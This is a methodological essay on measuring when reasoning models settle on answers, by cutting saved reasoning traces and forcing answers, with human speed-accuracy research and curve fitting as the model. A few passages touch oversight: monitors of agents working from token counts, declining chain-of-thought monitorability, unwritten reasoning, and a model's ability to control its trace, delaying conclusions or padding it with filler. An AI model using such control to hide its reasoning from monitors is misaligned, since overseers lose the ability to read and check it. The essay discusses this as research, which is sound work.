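The researchers told the models about the same limits, but the models answered with a single token either way, so the instruction could not give them more or less time. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 showed no reliable change. When someone broke only the wording of a rule, Gemini Pro 1.5 judged the rule broken in 70% of cases if told to reflect and 54% if told to hurry. Claude 3 Opus did so in 98% and 89% of cases, respectively. Both models shifted in the same direction as people. But when someone broke only the purpose of a rule, Claude's answers shifted in the opposite direction to people's. All four newer models the researchers tested reacted to the instructions in some way, two of them in the same direction as people.

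Announcing a token budget in the prompt changes both the prompt's wording and the amount of reasoning. To separate these effects, a researcher could generate traces with and without the announcement and cut every trace after the same number of reasoning tokens. Any difference between the forced answers would then come from the announcement and its effect on the text.

Nunes and colleagues also removed the words about time and varied the reasoning-effort setting in five models. Most models showed no detectable change in how they applied the rules. Claude Sonnet 5 gave less weight to a rule's wording at higher effort, whereas people gave it more weight after a delay. In a small additional check, Sonnet 5 returned a reasoning trace for only 3 of 24 answers at high effort. Raising the effort setting does not guarantee more reasoning, so researchers need to count the tokens the model wrote, just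 as psychologists need to record when people responded.

A hard cap on output may stop the model before it gives an answer. This happened by accident in *Same question, different history* (2026), an audit of several language models. With a fixed output limit, GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer only about 23% of the time and MiniMax-M2.7 about 80%, because they often used up the limit while still reasoning. Switching off the reasoning, and raising the limit for MiniMax, brought the rates to about 95% and 99%. Keeping only the complete answers from the first run would probably have selected the questions that needed the least reasoning. A truncation experiment avoids this problem by asking for an answer at every cut.

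### Cutting a trace without warning

Truncating a saved trace is the counterpart of a response signal, as long as the prompt doesn't mention a limit. If the cut comes after token 300, nothing later in the trace can have influenced the tokens that remain. When the model reads those tokens again, it recreates the internal state it had when it wrote them, apart from small rounding differences. The researcher forces an answer from this truncated copy, discards the copy, and returns to the saved trace for the next cut.

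A researcher can force an answer from each of several copies of the same trace, and each copy contains none of the answers forced from the others. No experiment on people can do this, because a person who has answered once remembers doing so. If the researcher instead left each forced answer in the trace and let the model continue, the experiment would resemble McElree's repeated responses, including the risk that one answer affects the next.

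*Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) checked that stopping a system's reasoning partway through does not change the text before the stop. On 768 questions, the system cancelled 369 traces, and each matched the start of the trace from an uninterrupted run, token for token. The other 399 traces were identical in both runs. This check only works if both runs make the same choice at every token. Most reasoning models choose tokens partly at random, so a second run usually produces a different trace, and it is safer to save one trace and cut copies of it.

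Titration was designed to compare ordinary decisions with interrupted ones, but Meyer and colleagues had to use different trials for each. A saved trace also allows this comparison within a single decision, because the complete trace is uninterrupted and the copies are interrupted versions of it.

If a model's training penalised long answers or cut them off, it may have learned to finish by a certain length, even when no limit is announced. The traces then reflect that habit, which is fine if the researcher wants to know how the model normally behaves.

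### How many cuts, and where

Cutting a trace more often takes little extra computation. If a researcher cuts an 8,000-token trace every 200 tokens and forces a 10-token answer at each cut, the 40 answers add only 400 tokens, or 5% of the trace's length. The model would also have to read about 160,000 tokens of truncated reasoning if it processed each cut from scratch, but most software can store and reuse the computations for the beginning that the cuts share.

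Fifty questions with one trace each and 40 cuts per trace give 2,000 forced answers, but the sample is only 50 decisions. Answers from neighbouring cuts usually agree because they come from nearly the same text. Adding cuts shows more precisely when each answer changed, but testing whether the pattern holds generally requires more questions. Running several traces per question shows whether the timing depends on the question or on the particular attempt.

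When the number of cuts is fixed, spacing them unevenly can be more informative. Psychologists put more of their lags where accuracy is rising quickly, because another measurement adds little long after the curve has levelled off. For a model, a researcher might cut at 0, 50, 100, 200 and 400 tokens, then every 400, and add cuts wherever the answers at two neighbouring cuts differ. The added cuts help locate changes that are already visible, but they won't find a brief change that reverses between two original cuts, so at least some traces should have closely spaced cuts throughout.

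The researcher also has to decide whether to cut the trace after a fixed number of tokens or at the end of a sentence. A fixed-token cut can split a number or a negation. If the trace contains "so the total is 102" and the cut falls after "10", the forced answer may be 10, even though the model wrote 102 in the full trace. Datta and colleagues avoid this by cutting only after complete steps.

Cutting between sentences has its own bias, because the model's writing then determines when the interruptions happen. A sentence often ends with a conclusion, so the model may look more settled there than it was halfway through. Sentences also vary in length, so ten of them may contain 80 tokens or 400. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) splits traces at paragraph breaks and also before sentences that begin with words marking a turn in the reasoning. If a trace contains "The answer is 12. Wait, I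 forgot the second case", a cut before "Wait" comes just after the model states a conclusion it is about to question. Such cuts are useful for finding changes of mind but don't represent typical moments in the trace.

*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) cuts where the model was most uncertain about which token to write next. It removes segments from the end of the trace, and in one condition removing 67.4% of the reasoning tokens reduced accuracy by 8.6%. This is useful for shortening reasoning, but it doesn't show what would happen after a cut at an arbitrary token, because the method deliberately picks places where the reasoning might branch.

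A reasonable compromise is to choose each cut point by token count, move it to the next sentence end, and record the number of tokens kept. Starting the count at a different random token in each trace keeps the cuts from repeatedly landing on the same part of a common layout, such as the end of an opening restatement.

Every cut must also keep the beginning of the trace, because only the beginning corresponds to a moment the model passed through. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* compares beginnings with equally long pieces taken from the middle, the end or random places. Those pieces help show where the useful text is.

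### Tokens kept or fraction of the trace

A researcher can report lag as a number of tokens or as a fraction of the whole trace. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses fractions to study maths problems solved in different languages, and summarises each curve by the area under it. Fractions put short and long traces on the same scale, which is convenient here because the same reasoning can take many more tokens in one language than in another.

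When a trace is cut, nobody knows what fraction of it is complete. Token 500 is halfway through only if the model stops at token 1,000, and when it stops depends partly on how the decision went. A model might settle on its answer at token 900 in two traces, but stop at token 1,000 in the first and at token 3,000 in the second because it checks its work. Both decisions came at the same token, but 90% of the way through the first trace and 30% of the way through the second. Training a model to check its answers for longer would therefore make its decisions seem earlier when measured as a fraction, even if nothing before them had changed.

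Measuring lag in tokens creates a different problem, because traces vary in length. Suppose a researcher sets the cutoff at token 2,000 for 100 traces, and 60 have already finished, 57 of them with correct answers. Of the 40 still running, 20 give a correct forced answer. Accuracy at that lag is 50% if the researcher counts only the traces still running, and 77% if the finished ones keep their answers. Under the first method, accuracy could fall at long lags because the easy questions have dropped out.

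Keeping the finished answers is closer to a response-signal experiment, in which people who have already decided wait for the tone and are counted at every later lag. It also keeps the same 100 questions in the curve at every point. A second curve for only the unfinished traces can show how answers to the harder questions develop, as long as the researcher reports how many traces remain at each point.

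Decisions made while the model is running have to be based on the token count, not the fraction of the trace completed. A monitor designed to intervene before an agent acts can detect that the agent has written 500 tokens, but it can't determine whether that is a tenth of the trace or nearly all of it. Fractions are still useful for describing finished traces, as long as the token counts are reported too.

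### What counts as time in a model

People can keep thinking while doing nothing visible, but a model makes no progress when it isn't computing, so waiting ten seconds between two tokens gives it no extra thinking. Time in seconds is useful for measuring cost and convenience. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* reports that stopping early cut the average time from 7.5 to 5.0 seconds per question, with 652 correct answers instead of 654. The same computation would take longer on a busier computer.

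Measuring lag in tokens at least tracks the model's own progress, but it leaves out the computation inside each forward pass, the run through all the model's layers that produces the next token. Counting layers gives a rough idea of how much this can matter. A 60-layer model that answers without reasoning uses 60 layers in sequence. After 100 reasoning tokens, it has made 101 passes, so up to 6,060 layers can have contributed one after another. If the model went through its layers four times for each token, it could use 240 layers in sequence before writing anything, and the lag would still be zero tokens.

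Models with this kind of repetition are called looped transformers. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly one. A hundred tokens from such a model could involve far more computation than a hundred from an ordinary model of the same size.

The amount of useful work per pass can also grow without a change in design. When OpenAI linked better unwritten reasoning to better text prediction in November 2026, its measure of prediction was the base model's perplexity, which is lower for models that predict text better. For a text of *N* tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

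$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that some changes to the model's architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. draganover collects further evidence for the link between unwritten reasoning and perplexity, and argues that all the leading developers should publish this relationship for their own models.

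The starting point of the curve in an interruption experiment can differ between models. A new model may start at the level its predecessor reached after 500 tokens. If both then settle at token 800, it would be wrong to say that they took the same time to decide, because the newer model may have formed much more of its decision before the first cut. Every experiment should therefore include a cut at zero tokens.

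OpenAI also studied how well models can control what they write in their reasoning, and found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect signs of how hard a model will be to monitor. Control over the reasoning also matters for timing, because a model that has it could delay stating a conclusion, or fill 500 tokens with text that contributes little to the answer. Two equally long pieces of reasoning from the same model might then differ greatly in how much they contribute to the answer.

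Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots and found no gain in accuracy. Repeating this test for each new model is one way to check whether the words of the reasoning matter. If accuracy rises as much with dots as with the real reasoning, the extra forward passes may be enough to explain the gain.

Tokens remain the most practical unit for comparing conditions within one model, because a researcher can count them exactly and cut at any of them. Between models, comparing the order of events is safer. If one model's forced answer becomes correct before the key intermediate result appears in its trace, and another's becomes correct only afterwards, the two models use their written reasoning differently, even if their tokens aren't comparable.

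## Getting an answer out without creating one

A model will give some answer wherever a researcher cuts its trace, even if it has not decided anything. Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question is C. A model that has worked this out answers C. A model that has only ruled out A and B will pick C about half the time. A model that has only restated the question may also pick C, because it has to answer and is biased toward that letter. The researcher can therefore record the same answer in all three cases.

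### How psychologists handle forced guesses

People find it hard to answer on cue, so psychologists train them. In *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, Franck and Wagers (2020) had participants judge at each of 18 tones whether a word had appeared in the sentence they had just read. Participants spent the first of four sessions practising, with feedback whenever they took longer than 200 milliseconds to begin responding. Until they had decided, they pressed the "yes" and "no" buttons together, which let them respond on time without inventing an answer.

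Other experiments train people to guess. In *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset*, participants practised with stimuli that lasted 83 milliseconds or less and had to answer at the deadline with a random finger if they had not seen enough. Practice continued until the standard deviation of their response times fell below 50 milliseconds. Without this training, people might take longer when they are unsure, which would give hard trials more processing time than easy ones.

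Researchers also typically discard responses that miss the short window after the signal, according to *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*. This is safe if few responses are late. *Speed-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Brain and Behavior* reports losing fewer than five responses per condition on average. If many were late, discarding them would probably remove the hardest trials and make people look more accurate than they were.

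Time pressure can make people guess. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects can be explained by a diffusion/fast-guess mixture model* reanalyses an experiment in which people judged the tilt of a striped patch under five levels of time pressure. When the pressure was high, people sometimes pressed a button as soon as the patch appeared, without judging it. Responses faster than 300 milliseconds were no more accurate than chance. But guessing does not fully explain why accuracy varies with response time, as Reed's experiment showed. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes another test, by Swensson, in which people compared the lengths of two rectangles. When the comparison was hard, accuracy still varied with response time after Swensson removed the likely guesses.

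Guesses also tend to favour one response. Someone who says "yes" whenever they are unsure will be right every time the word was in the sentence, even if they remember nothing. Psychologists therefore compare how often people say "yes" when the word was there and when it wasn't, usually by calculating d′, which corrects for this bias. A model that hasn't worked anything out but says "yes" to 80% of questions at early cuts will likewise score 80% on the questions whose answer is yes.

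Even a prompt, unbiased answer is based on slightly old evidence, because signals take time to travel from the eye to the brain and from the brain to the hand. Psychologists call this delay non-decision time and usually estimate it by fitting an evidence-accumulation model to response times. Bompas, Sumner and Hedge (*Non-Decision Time*, 2024) found that published estimates range from zero, which is biologically impossible, to more than a second. They propose measuring the delay directly, by finding how late a competing stimulus can appear and still affect the response. Across 11 data sets from people and monkeys, this measure changed with the brightness, colour and size of the stimulus, as it should, but not with caution or attention.

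If the delay is 150 milliseconds and someone answers 520 milliseconds after a picture appears, the answer can reflect only the first 370 milliseconds of the picture. *Evidence for deficient motor planning in ADHD* describes an experiment in which people had to start moving less than 100 milliseconds after a target appeared. The direction they moved in was unrelated to the target.

A language model has the opposite problem because it can use every word of the truncated trace and may keep working after the cut.

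### Two suffixes, two answers

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested whether repeated forced answers show that a model has finished reasoning. They generated traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on three sets of competition mathematics problems, using three random seeds. Then they cut copies of each trace every 64 tokens and forced an answer of at most 32 tokens at each cut. They tested every stopping rule on the same saved traces, so the reasoning did not vary between rules.

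At each of 46,360 cuts, the researchers forced an answer with each of two differently worded suffixes. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. If the model had already settled on an answer, right or wrong, it should have given that answer with both suffixes, so early in a trace the answer often depended on the suffix's wording.

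Over all the cuts, accuracy with the two suffixes differed by only 0.9 percentage points. A curve of average accuracy would therefore look much the same with either suffix, but the settling point of a single trace could be quite different.

In two traces, the model repeated a wrong early answer at successive cuts before it reached the correct one. One problem asked for the cosine of an angle, and the correct answer was −24/25. The model's first forced answer was 0, and it gave the same answer at the next 26 cuts, up to token 1,728 of a 3,683-token trace. It later switched to −24/25, which was its final answer. Another problem asked what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. From token 384 to token 1,600, every forced answer was the letter D, although the question had no lettered options. The correct answer, 1/8, appeared only at the last cut.

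To find out how common such cases are, two annotators independently labelled 134 cases in which the forced answers agreed but were wrong. Of these, 24.6% were settled errors, where the model had arrived at the wrong answer. In 56.7% the model had not yet arrived at any answer, and the other 18.7% came from the format of the forced answer, like the letter D. The cases all come from one model on one set of problems, and the rule for selecting them required only a few forced answers to agree. With a stricter rule, settled errors would probably make up a larger share of the cases.

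### Why agreement within a trace is weak evidence

Mo and colleagues then searched for a rule that could safely stop the reasoning once the forced answers agreed. They tried 3,520 rules, which required 60%, 80% or all of the latest 1 to 30 forced answers to match. The rules also varied in how often they forced an answer, how early they could stop the reasoning and which answers they accepted.

Before looking at the held-out problems, the researchers set three gates. Each gate limited the loss of accuracy and required a minimum saving in tokens, with some saving in most of the 18 combinations of model, problem set and seed. They calculated the saving after subtracting the tokens used for forced answers.

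| Gate | Largest accuracy loss allowed | Smallest saving allowed | Smallest loss by any agreement rule with that saving | Result of the confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 points | 10% | 2.7 points | 0.33 points lost, 28.2% saved |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | 6.2 points | 1.03 points lost, 29.6% saved |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | 11.8 points | 2.75 points lost, 31.9% saved |

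None of the 3,520 rules passed any gate. Only 40 kept the loss within one point, and the best of those saved 0.2% of the tokens. One rule came closer when the researchers gave equal weight to every problem instead of every combination. It stayed within the one-point limit and saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%. On the training problems, 478 rules had passed the conservative gate, so a study with only one set of problems could easily have reported a success.

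The confidence rule comes from DEER, an existing early-stopping method. The rule forces an answer when the model reaches a turning point in its reasoning, such as the word "Wait", and ends the reasoning if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. The rule passed all three gates, and passed again on two models the researchers had not used to choose the settings.

DEER differs from the agreement rules in what it measures and where it cuts, so Mo and colleagues changed one at a time. With the loss held to one point, agreement at DEER's turning points saved 3.9%, while confidence at the regularly spaced cuts saved 13.9%. Confidence accounts for more of the improvement, but it still failed every gate at the regular cuts. The larger saving is a good reason to record the probability of each forced answer along with the answer. It doesn't show that high confidence marks when the model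 decides, because the test measured only whether stopping there was safe and efficient.

Agreement does badly because the answers from one trace are not independent. If three people solve a problem separately and each has a 30% chance of making a mistake, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But if a model makes an early mistake in 30% of its traces and a researcher cuts each trace at three later points, all three copies of those traces contain the same mistake. All three answers could then be wrong in close to 30% of traces. An early default can repeat in the same way.

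Requiring more agreement helps only up to a point. When Mo and colleagues required 12 matching answers in a row, 10.6% of stops (216) were still on an answer that changed later in the trace. In 155 of these, the model would have gone on to correct a wrong answer, and in 16 it would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Requiring 30 matching answers lowered the share only to 7.2%. The researchers did not vary how independent the answers were, so they did not directly test their explanation, which rests on the structure of the method.

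### How models keep working after the cut

Inserting the end-of-thinking marker doesn't always stop the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied two methods that insert the marker partway through a trace. Sometimes the model kept reasoning in its answer and later wrote a second marker. On average, this happened in fewer than 3% of traces for two of the four models, but in 16% to 28% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B and 23% to 34% for QwQ-32B, depending on the method. It never happened when a model ended its reasoning naturally.

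The problem was worst with early cuts. On one set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B wrote a second marker about 40% of the time when the cut removed at least 90% of the trace. On the hardest competition problems, the traces with a second marker had a median of 4,674 tokens before it, with 22 uses of "Wait".

This extra reasoning can supply the answer. Koh and colleagues made the model pay more attention to the inserted marker, which stopped most of the continued reasoning. In 99 mathematics traces where the model had originally kept reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. Without that check, a researcher would have concluded that the correct answer was available at the cut in 91.9% of the traces, when the model worked some of those answers out afterwards.

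The same thing can ruin the cut at zero tokens. When Koh and colleagues skipped QwQ-32B's reasoning entirely, it wrote answers averaging 4,794 tokens, about as long as its usual reasoning, and was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 83.1% with full reasoning. A curve starting at 79.7% would suggest that the model could solve most of these problems immediately.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, use the term "reasoning leakage" for a model continuing its reasoning in the answer after being cut off. On hard problems, early cuts sometimes made answers ten times longer. Adding the opening of the required answer format after the end-of-reasoning marker tended to make mathematics answers shorter and less accurate, which suggests that the longer answers had contained useful reasoning. It made little difference on programming tasks, because models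 often kept reasoning in code comments. The smallest model they tested often gave its answer first and explained it afterwards. This doesn't distort the timing as long as the researcher scores the first answer and ignores any later correction.

The recorded lag should include reasoning written after the cut. Psychologists add people's average response time to the delay before the signal. Similarly, if a researcher cuts a trace at token 500 and the model writes another 1,300 tokens before it answers, the lag is 1,800 tokens.

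The suffix also adds computation, even when the model answers at once, because the model processes every word of it and the answer can draw on the results. The model can't use the suffix to write down an intermediate step, since the researcher chose the words, but a 15-token suffix still gives it 15 more positions at which to combine information from the question and the trace. A researcher can check for this by padding a short suffix with neutral words, much as Lanham and colleagues did with dots. If accuracy rises, the suffix is helping to produce the answer.

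### Whether an abrupt ending changes the answer

Models learn from traces that end naturally, so a trace that stops in the middle may be unlike anything in their training. *CALM* argues that this mismatch lowers accuracy. If so, a wrong forced answer might mean only that the model handles interruptions badly.

Koh and colleagues found that the answer often appears just before the end-of-thinking marker in complete traces, but rarely in traces cut early. When they added a short phrase before the inserted marker to introduce the answer, the share of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B traces with a second marker fell from 16.3% to 0.1%, and the average answer shrank from 1,252 tokens to 444. Accuracy rose slightly, from 73.3% to 74.6%. Much of the continued reasoning was therefore caused by ending the trace without introducing the answer.

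Simply banning the second marker did not work. Answers grew to an average of 2,189 tokens, and accuracy fell to 69.4%. A missing second marker therefore does not prove that the model stopped reasoning, so researchers also need to check the length of the answers.

The right suffix also depends on the model. *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) measures how uncertain a model is right after the end-of-thinking marker. For some older models, the researchers had to add "The final answer:" after the marker to tell from this uncertainty when accuracy had levelled off. Two newer models did not need the extra words. A suffix that worked in one study may distort the answers of another model.

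Wu and colleagues found that forced answers generally became more accurate as they cut the reasoning later, so even after an abrupt ending, the answers reflected how far the reasoning had progressed. But interrupting the model could lower accuracy by a few points at every cut. The *VERS* results described earlier suggest a larger effect, because accuracy fell much less when the model stopped at the same place but wrote its answer normally. Some of that gap may come from the awkward request, and some from reasoning the model did while writing the longer answer.

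A simple test is to force an answer at the natural end of the trace. No reasoning is missing there, so if the forced answer often differs from the model's own final answer, the suffix or the answer format is changing the answer. This test can't show how an interruption affects the answer earlier in the trace. To measure that, a researcher can cut the same trace at the same earlier point, with and without a phrase that introduces the answer, and keep both answers short.

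### Controls for a forced answer

No single control separates a decision from a guess, but each of these removes one other explanation:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| No trace | The model could give the answer from the question alone, or by default |
| A trace from another question, cut to the same length | Any text that looks like reasoning would have helped |
| Several suffixes at each cut | The answer depends on the wording of the request |
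| A cap on answer length | The model worked the answer out after the cut |
| Sampled answers as well as the most probable one | A near tie looks like a firm answer |
| An option to say "undecided" | The model guessed only because it had to choose |

The control without a trace also gives a better baseline than chance, because default answers are not random. If a model already scores 40% without a trace, a score of 42% after 500 tokens is weak evidence of progress, even though chance is 25%.

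When borrowing a trace from another question, the researcher should choose one that leads to a different answer, to see whether the model copies that answer. If the last number calculated in the borrowed trace is 102, and the model gives 102 as its answer to the original question, the suffix is making the model repeat the latest number. The suffix may do the same with a real trace, where the latest number is often only an intermediate result.

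The token limit must be high enough to fit the answer. Mo and colleagues allowed 32 tokens, which is enough for most numbers but not for a computer program. If the model reaches the limit without answering, the researcher should record no answer and report how often this happens. Excluding these interruptions would bias the results toward points where the model could answer easily.

Researchers often use greedy answers, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. A greedy answer of C looks the same whether C has a probability of .99 or leads D by .30 to .28. Sampling 20 answers from the same cut would show the difference. *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting* describes a stopping rule that samples several answers at each cut and counts how many are different. But 20 matching samples still come from one trace, so they show only that the model's current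 answer is firm, and the next sentence of the trace could change it.

An "undecided" option lets a model indicate that it has not yet settled on an answer, as pressing both buttons does for a person. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) uses a similar option. When the model shows signs of reconsidering, the method prompts it to judge whether its reasoning so far is enough to produce an answer, and lets it continue if not.

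The wording of this option also matters. A model told to answer only if certain will choose "undecided" more often than one told to give its best guess, even after identical reasoning. The option can also hide partial information, because a model that has narrowed four choices down to two may reasonably choose it. A better design cuts two copies of the trace at the same point, then offers the option in one and forces a choice in the other. If the first copy produces "undecided" but the forced choices still beat the no-trace baseline on the same questions, the model has partial information but has not yet decided.

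## Fitting the time-course curve

Forcing answers at a dozen lags gives a dozen points on a graph. Psychologists fit a smooth curve to the points so they can describe the whole time course with three numbers (the intercept, rate and asymptote) and compare those numbers between tasks or groups of people.

### Scoring the answers with d′

Psychologists usually plot d′ (d-prime), the score that corrects for a bias towards one response. Suppose people judge whether sentences are acceptable. A "yes" to an acceptable sentence is a hit, and a "yes" to an unacceptable one is a false alarm. Then

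$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(.50) is 0, *z*(.84) is about 1 and *z*(.16) is about −1.

Suppose one person has 90% hits and 50% false alarms, and another has 74% and 26%. The first has a d′ of 1.28 − 0 = 1.28, and the second has 0.64 − (−0.64), which is also about 1.28. They tell the sentences apart equally well, but if half the sentences are acceptable, the first person is right 70% of the time and the second 74%, because the first says "yes" more often.

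The bias can change with lag. In the experiment reported in *Adaptive changes of response criterion in recognition memory*, 18 students judged whether they had seen photographs before, at six lags from 100 to 1,500 milliseconds. For one group, 90% of the pictures at the shortest lags were old and 90% at the longest were new. For another group, the proportions were reversed. The students weren't told this, but they became more willing to say "new" at the lags where new pictures were common, while d′ did not differ reliably between the groups. A model that answers from separate copies of a trace can't learn such a pattern during the experiment. But it may still favour "yes" more at early cuts than at late ones, so a researcher needs both rates at every cut.

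A perfect score gives an infinite d′ because *z*(1) is infinite. The usual remedy, which the photograph experiment also used, is to add 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the total. With 20 questions of each kind, a perfect score then gives a d′ of 3.96, and with 200 of each kind it gives 5.62. The asymptote for a model that answers everything correctly therefore depends on how many questions the researcher asked, so comparisons between conditions need equal numbers of questions.

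### The standard curve

Most studies use an equation that *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* credits to Wickelgren:

$$d'(t) = \begin{cases} \lambda\left(1 - e^{-\beta(t-\delta)}\right) & t > \delta \\ 0 & t \le \delta \end{cases}$$

Here *t* is the lag. The intercept δ is the lag at which d′ starts to rise above zero, the rate β sets how fast it then rises, and the asymptote λ is the level it approaches with unlimited time. The inverse of the rate, 1/β, is the time d′ takes to rise from zero to 63% of λ.

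For a language model, *t* would be the number of reasoning tokens kept. Let λ be 3, δ be 200 tokens and 1/β be 400 tokens. At 600 tokens, the model is 400 tokens past the intercept, so d′ is 3(1 − *e*⁻¹), or about 1.90. At 1,000 tokens it is 3(1 − *e*⁻²), or about 2.59. Each further 400 tokens closes 63% of the remaining gap:

| Tokens kept | 200 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
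| d′ | 0 | 1.18 | 1.90 | 2.59 | 2.97 |
| Accuracy on yes-or-no questions, without bias | 50% | 72% | 83% | 90% | 93% |

### Comparing conditions

To compare two conditions, a researcher chooses, for each parameter, whether the conditions share one value or have separate values. With three parameters, there are eight possible models, ranging from one curve for both conditions to two curves with no shared parameters. Adding a parameter never makes the best fit worse, so the researcher keeps it only if the improvement outweighs a penalty for the added flexibility.

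Heitz and Engle's 2007 comparison of people with more and less working memory is a simple case, because the two groups' curves could share an intercept and an asymptote and differ only in rate. Participants pressed a key to identify the middle letter of a string such as HHSHH. Heitz and Engle concluded that people with more working memory process such displays more efficiently. But they used deadlines, so the groups may also have differed in how they prepared.

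In *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism*, Johns, Matsuki and Van Dyke (2015) compared sentences instead of people. Five Yale undergraduates heard sentences such as "The book ripped" and "The book laughed" and judged whether each was acceptable. In longer versions, four or eight words came between the noun and the final verb, as in "The book that the editor admired ripped". The students pressed a key at each of 15 tones, which began just before the verb and were 350 milliseconds apart.

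The question was how listeners find the noun again when they hear the verb. If they search back through the sentence, eight intervening words should take longer than four. If they can retrieve the noun directly, the number of words should affect how often they succeed but not how long it takes. Johns and colleagues fitted increasingly flexible models to the averaged data and to each student. Adjusted *R*² is the share of the variation in d′ that the curves account for, with a penalty for extra parameters:

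| What may differ between the sentence types | Adjusted *R*², averaged data |
|---|---|
| Nothing | .585 |
| Asymptote, short sentences against both longer types | .903 |
| Asymptote, all three types | .980 |
| The same, plus intercept, short against longer | .992 |
| The same, plus intercept, all three types | .992 |
| Three asymptotes, plus rate, short against longer | .996 |

Over the last four tones, d′ averaged 3.58 for the short sentences, 2.55 with four words in between and 1.45 with eight. Separate asymptotes therefore improved the fit most. Giving the short sentences their own intercept helped a little more, but adding a third intercept did not improve the fit for any of the five students. Johns and colleagues concluded that listeners need extra time when the noun is no longer the last thing they heard, and that they need the same extra time whether four or eight words come in between,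 which favours direct retrieval.

The data were much less clear about whether the curves for longer sentences left chance later or rose more slowly. In one fit, the curve for the short sentences left chance at 0.83 seconds and those for the longer ones at 1.22, and all of them then rose at the same rate. In the other, every curve left chance at 0.89 seconds, but 1/β was 0.87 seconds for the short sentences and 2.28 for the longer ones. The second fit was slightly better on the averaged data, but for two of the five students it required implausibly high asymptotes. The choice of fit also changed the asymptote for the middle sentences from 2.69 to 3.26.

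The choice of fit didn't matter to Johns and colleagues, because both fits imply two speeds, not three. It would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know when information first became available, because that moment came 0.39 seconds later for the longer sentences in one fit and at the same time in the other.

### Why intercept and rate are hard to separate

A late start followed by a fast rise can look much like an early start followed by a slow one. For example, a second curve with the same asymptote as the worked example, but starting at token 300 with a 1/β of 300 tokens, matches it at token 600, where both reach 1.90. At token 1,000, the worked example is at 2.59 and the second curve is at 2.71. With 100 questions of each kind, the sampling error in d′ there would be about 0.24, twice the difference. The curves differ more at token 300, where the first has reached 0.66 and the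 second is still at zero. An experiment whose first cut comes at token 600 would have almost no chance of telling them apart.

Human experiments often have this problem. In *Statistical properties of the speed-accuracy trade-off (SAT) paradigm in sentence processing*, Pankratz, Yadav and colleagues (2021) simulated data with known differences between conditions, based on Franck and Wagers' 18-tone experiment. They recovered the difference in asymptote but consistently failed to recover the differences in rate and intercept. One explanation they offer is that few points fall near the start of the curve. On Franck and Wagers' average estimates, d′ comes within 3% of its asymptote about two seconds after the sentence ends. The tones continued to six seconds, so responses during most of that period carried almost no information about speed.

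Pankratz and colleagues also suspect that the equation has too many parameters for such data, since intercept and rate both describe speed. In Franck and Wagers' estimates, higher rates tended to go with earlier intercepts (correlation −.32). Some of this correlation may reflect people who are quick in both respects, because the kind of fitting error in the example above would push it in the positive direction.

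As a result, these experiments have low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Franck and Wagers tested 25 people. When Pankratz and colleagues simulated the experiment with between 5 and 2,000 participants, the power to detect differences in rate or intercept reached the customary 80% only with very large samples. To get around the trade-off between the two, some researchers combine them into δ + 1/β, the lag at which the curve reaches 63% of its asymptote, but the power for that measure was still well below 80% with 2,000 participants. The differences in Franck and Wagers' data were small, and larger ones would be easier to detect. Still, the argument for direct retrieval depends on finding no difference in speed, and an experiment with five students is weak evidence that there is none.

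Logačev and Bozkurt (2021), in *Statistical Power in Response Signal Paradigm Experiments*, reached a similar conclusion from simulations with 10 to 50 participants and 17 lags. When participants answered once per trial, nearly all designs had at least 80% power to detect an asymptote difference of more than 0.6. Power was often below 50% for intercept differences and lower still for rate differences. Having participants answer several times per trial reduced power for all three parameters, because successive answers in a trial are correlated and add less information than independent answers would. With this design, power to detect a 150-millisecond difference in 1/β was below 50%, and in most cases below 25%.

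The order in which researchers test the parameters also affects the result. Logačev and Bozkurt found that starting with a single shared curve and adding parameters was better at detecting differences in asymptote and intercept, while starting with separate curves and removing parameters was better at detecting differences in rate. Two researchers who fit the same data in opposite orders could therefore disagree about which parameter differs.

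Truncation solves part of this problem. People's answers near the intercept are scarce and hard to collect, but a researcher can cut a model's trace every 20 tokens in the region where the curves separate. Answers at neighbouring cuts are still correlated, so to estimate the uncertainty of a fitted parameter, the researcher should resample whole questions, keeping all the cuts of a trace together, and refit the curve each time.

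### Least squares and hierarchical fitting

The traditional method is least squares. For each person separately, a computer searches for the values of λ, β and δ that minimise the squared distances between the curve and the measured d′ values. The search can end at a poor solution, so Johns and colleagues ran four different algorithms ten times each from random starting values and kept the best result. Least squares gives a single best value for each parameter, so by itself it does not show when a quite different combination of intercept and rate would fit almost as well.

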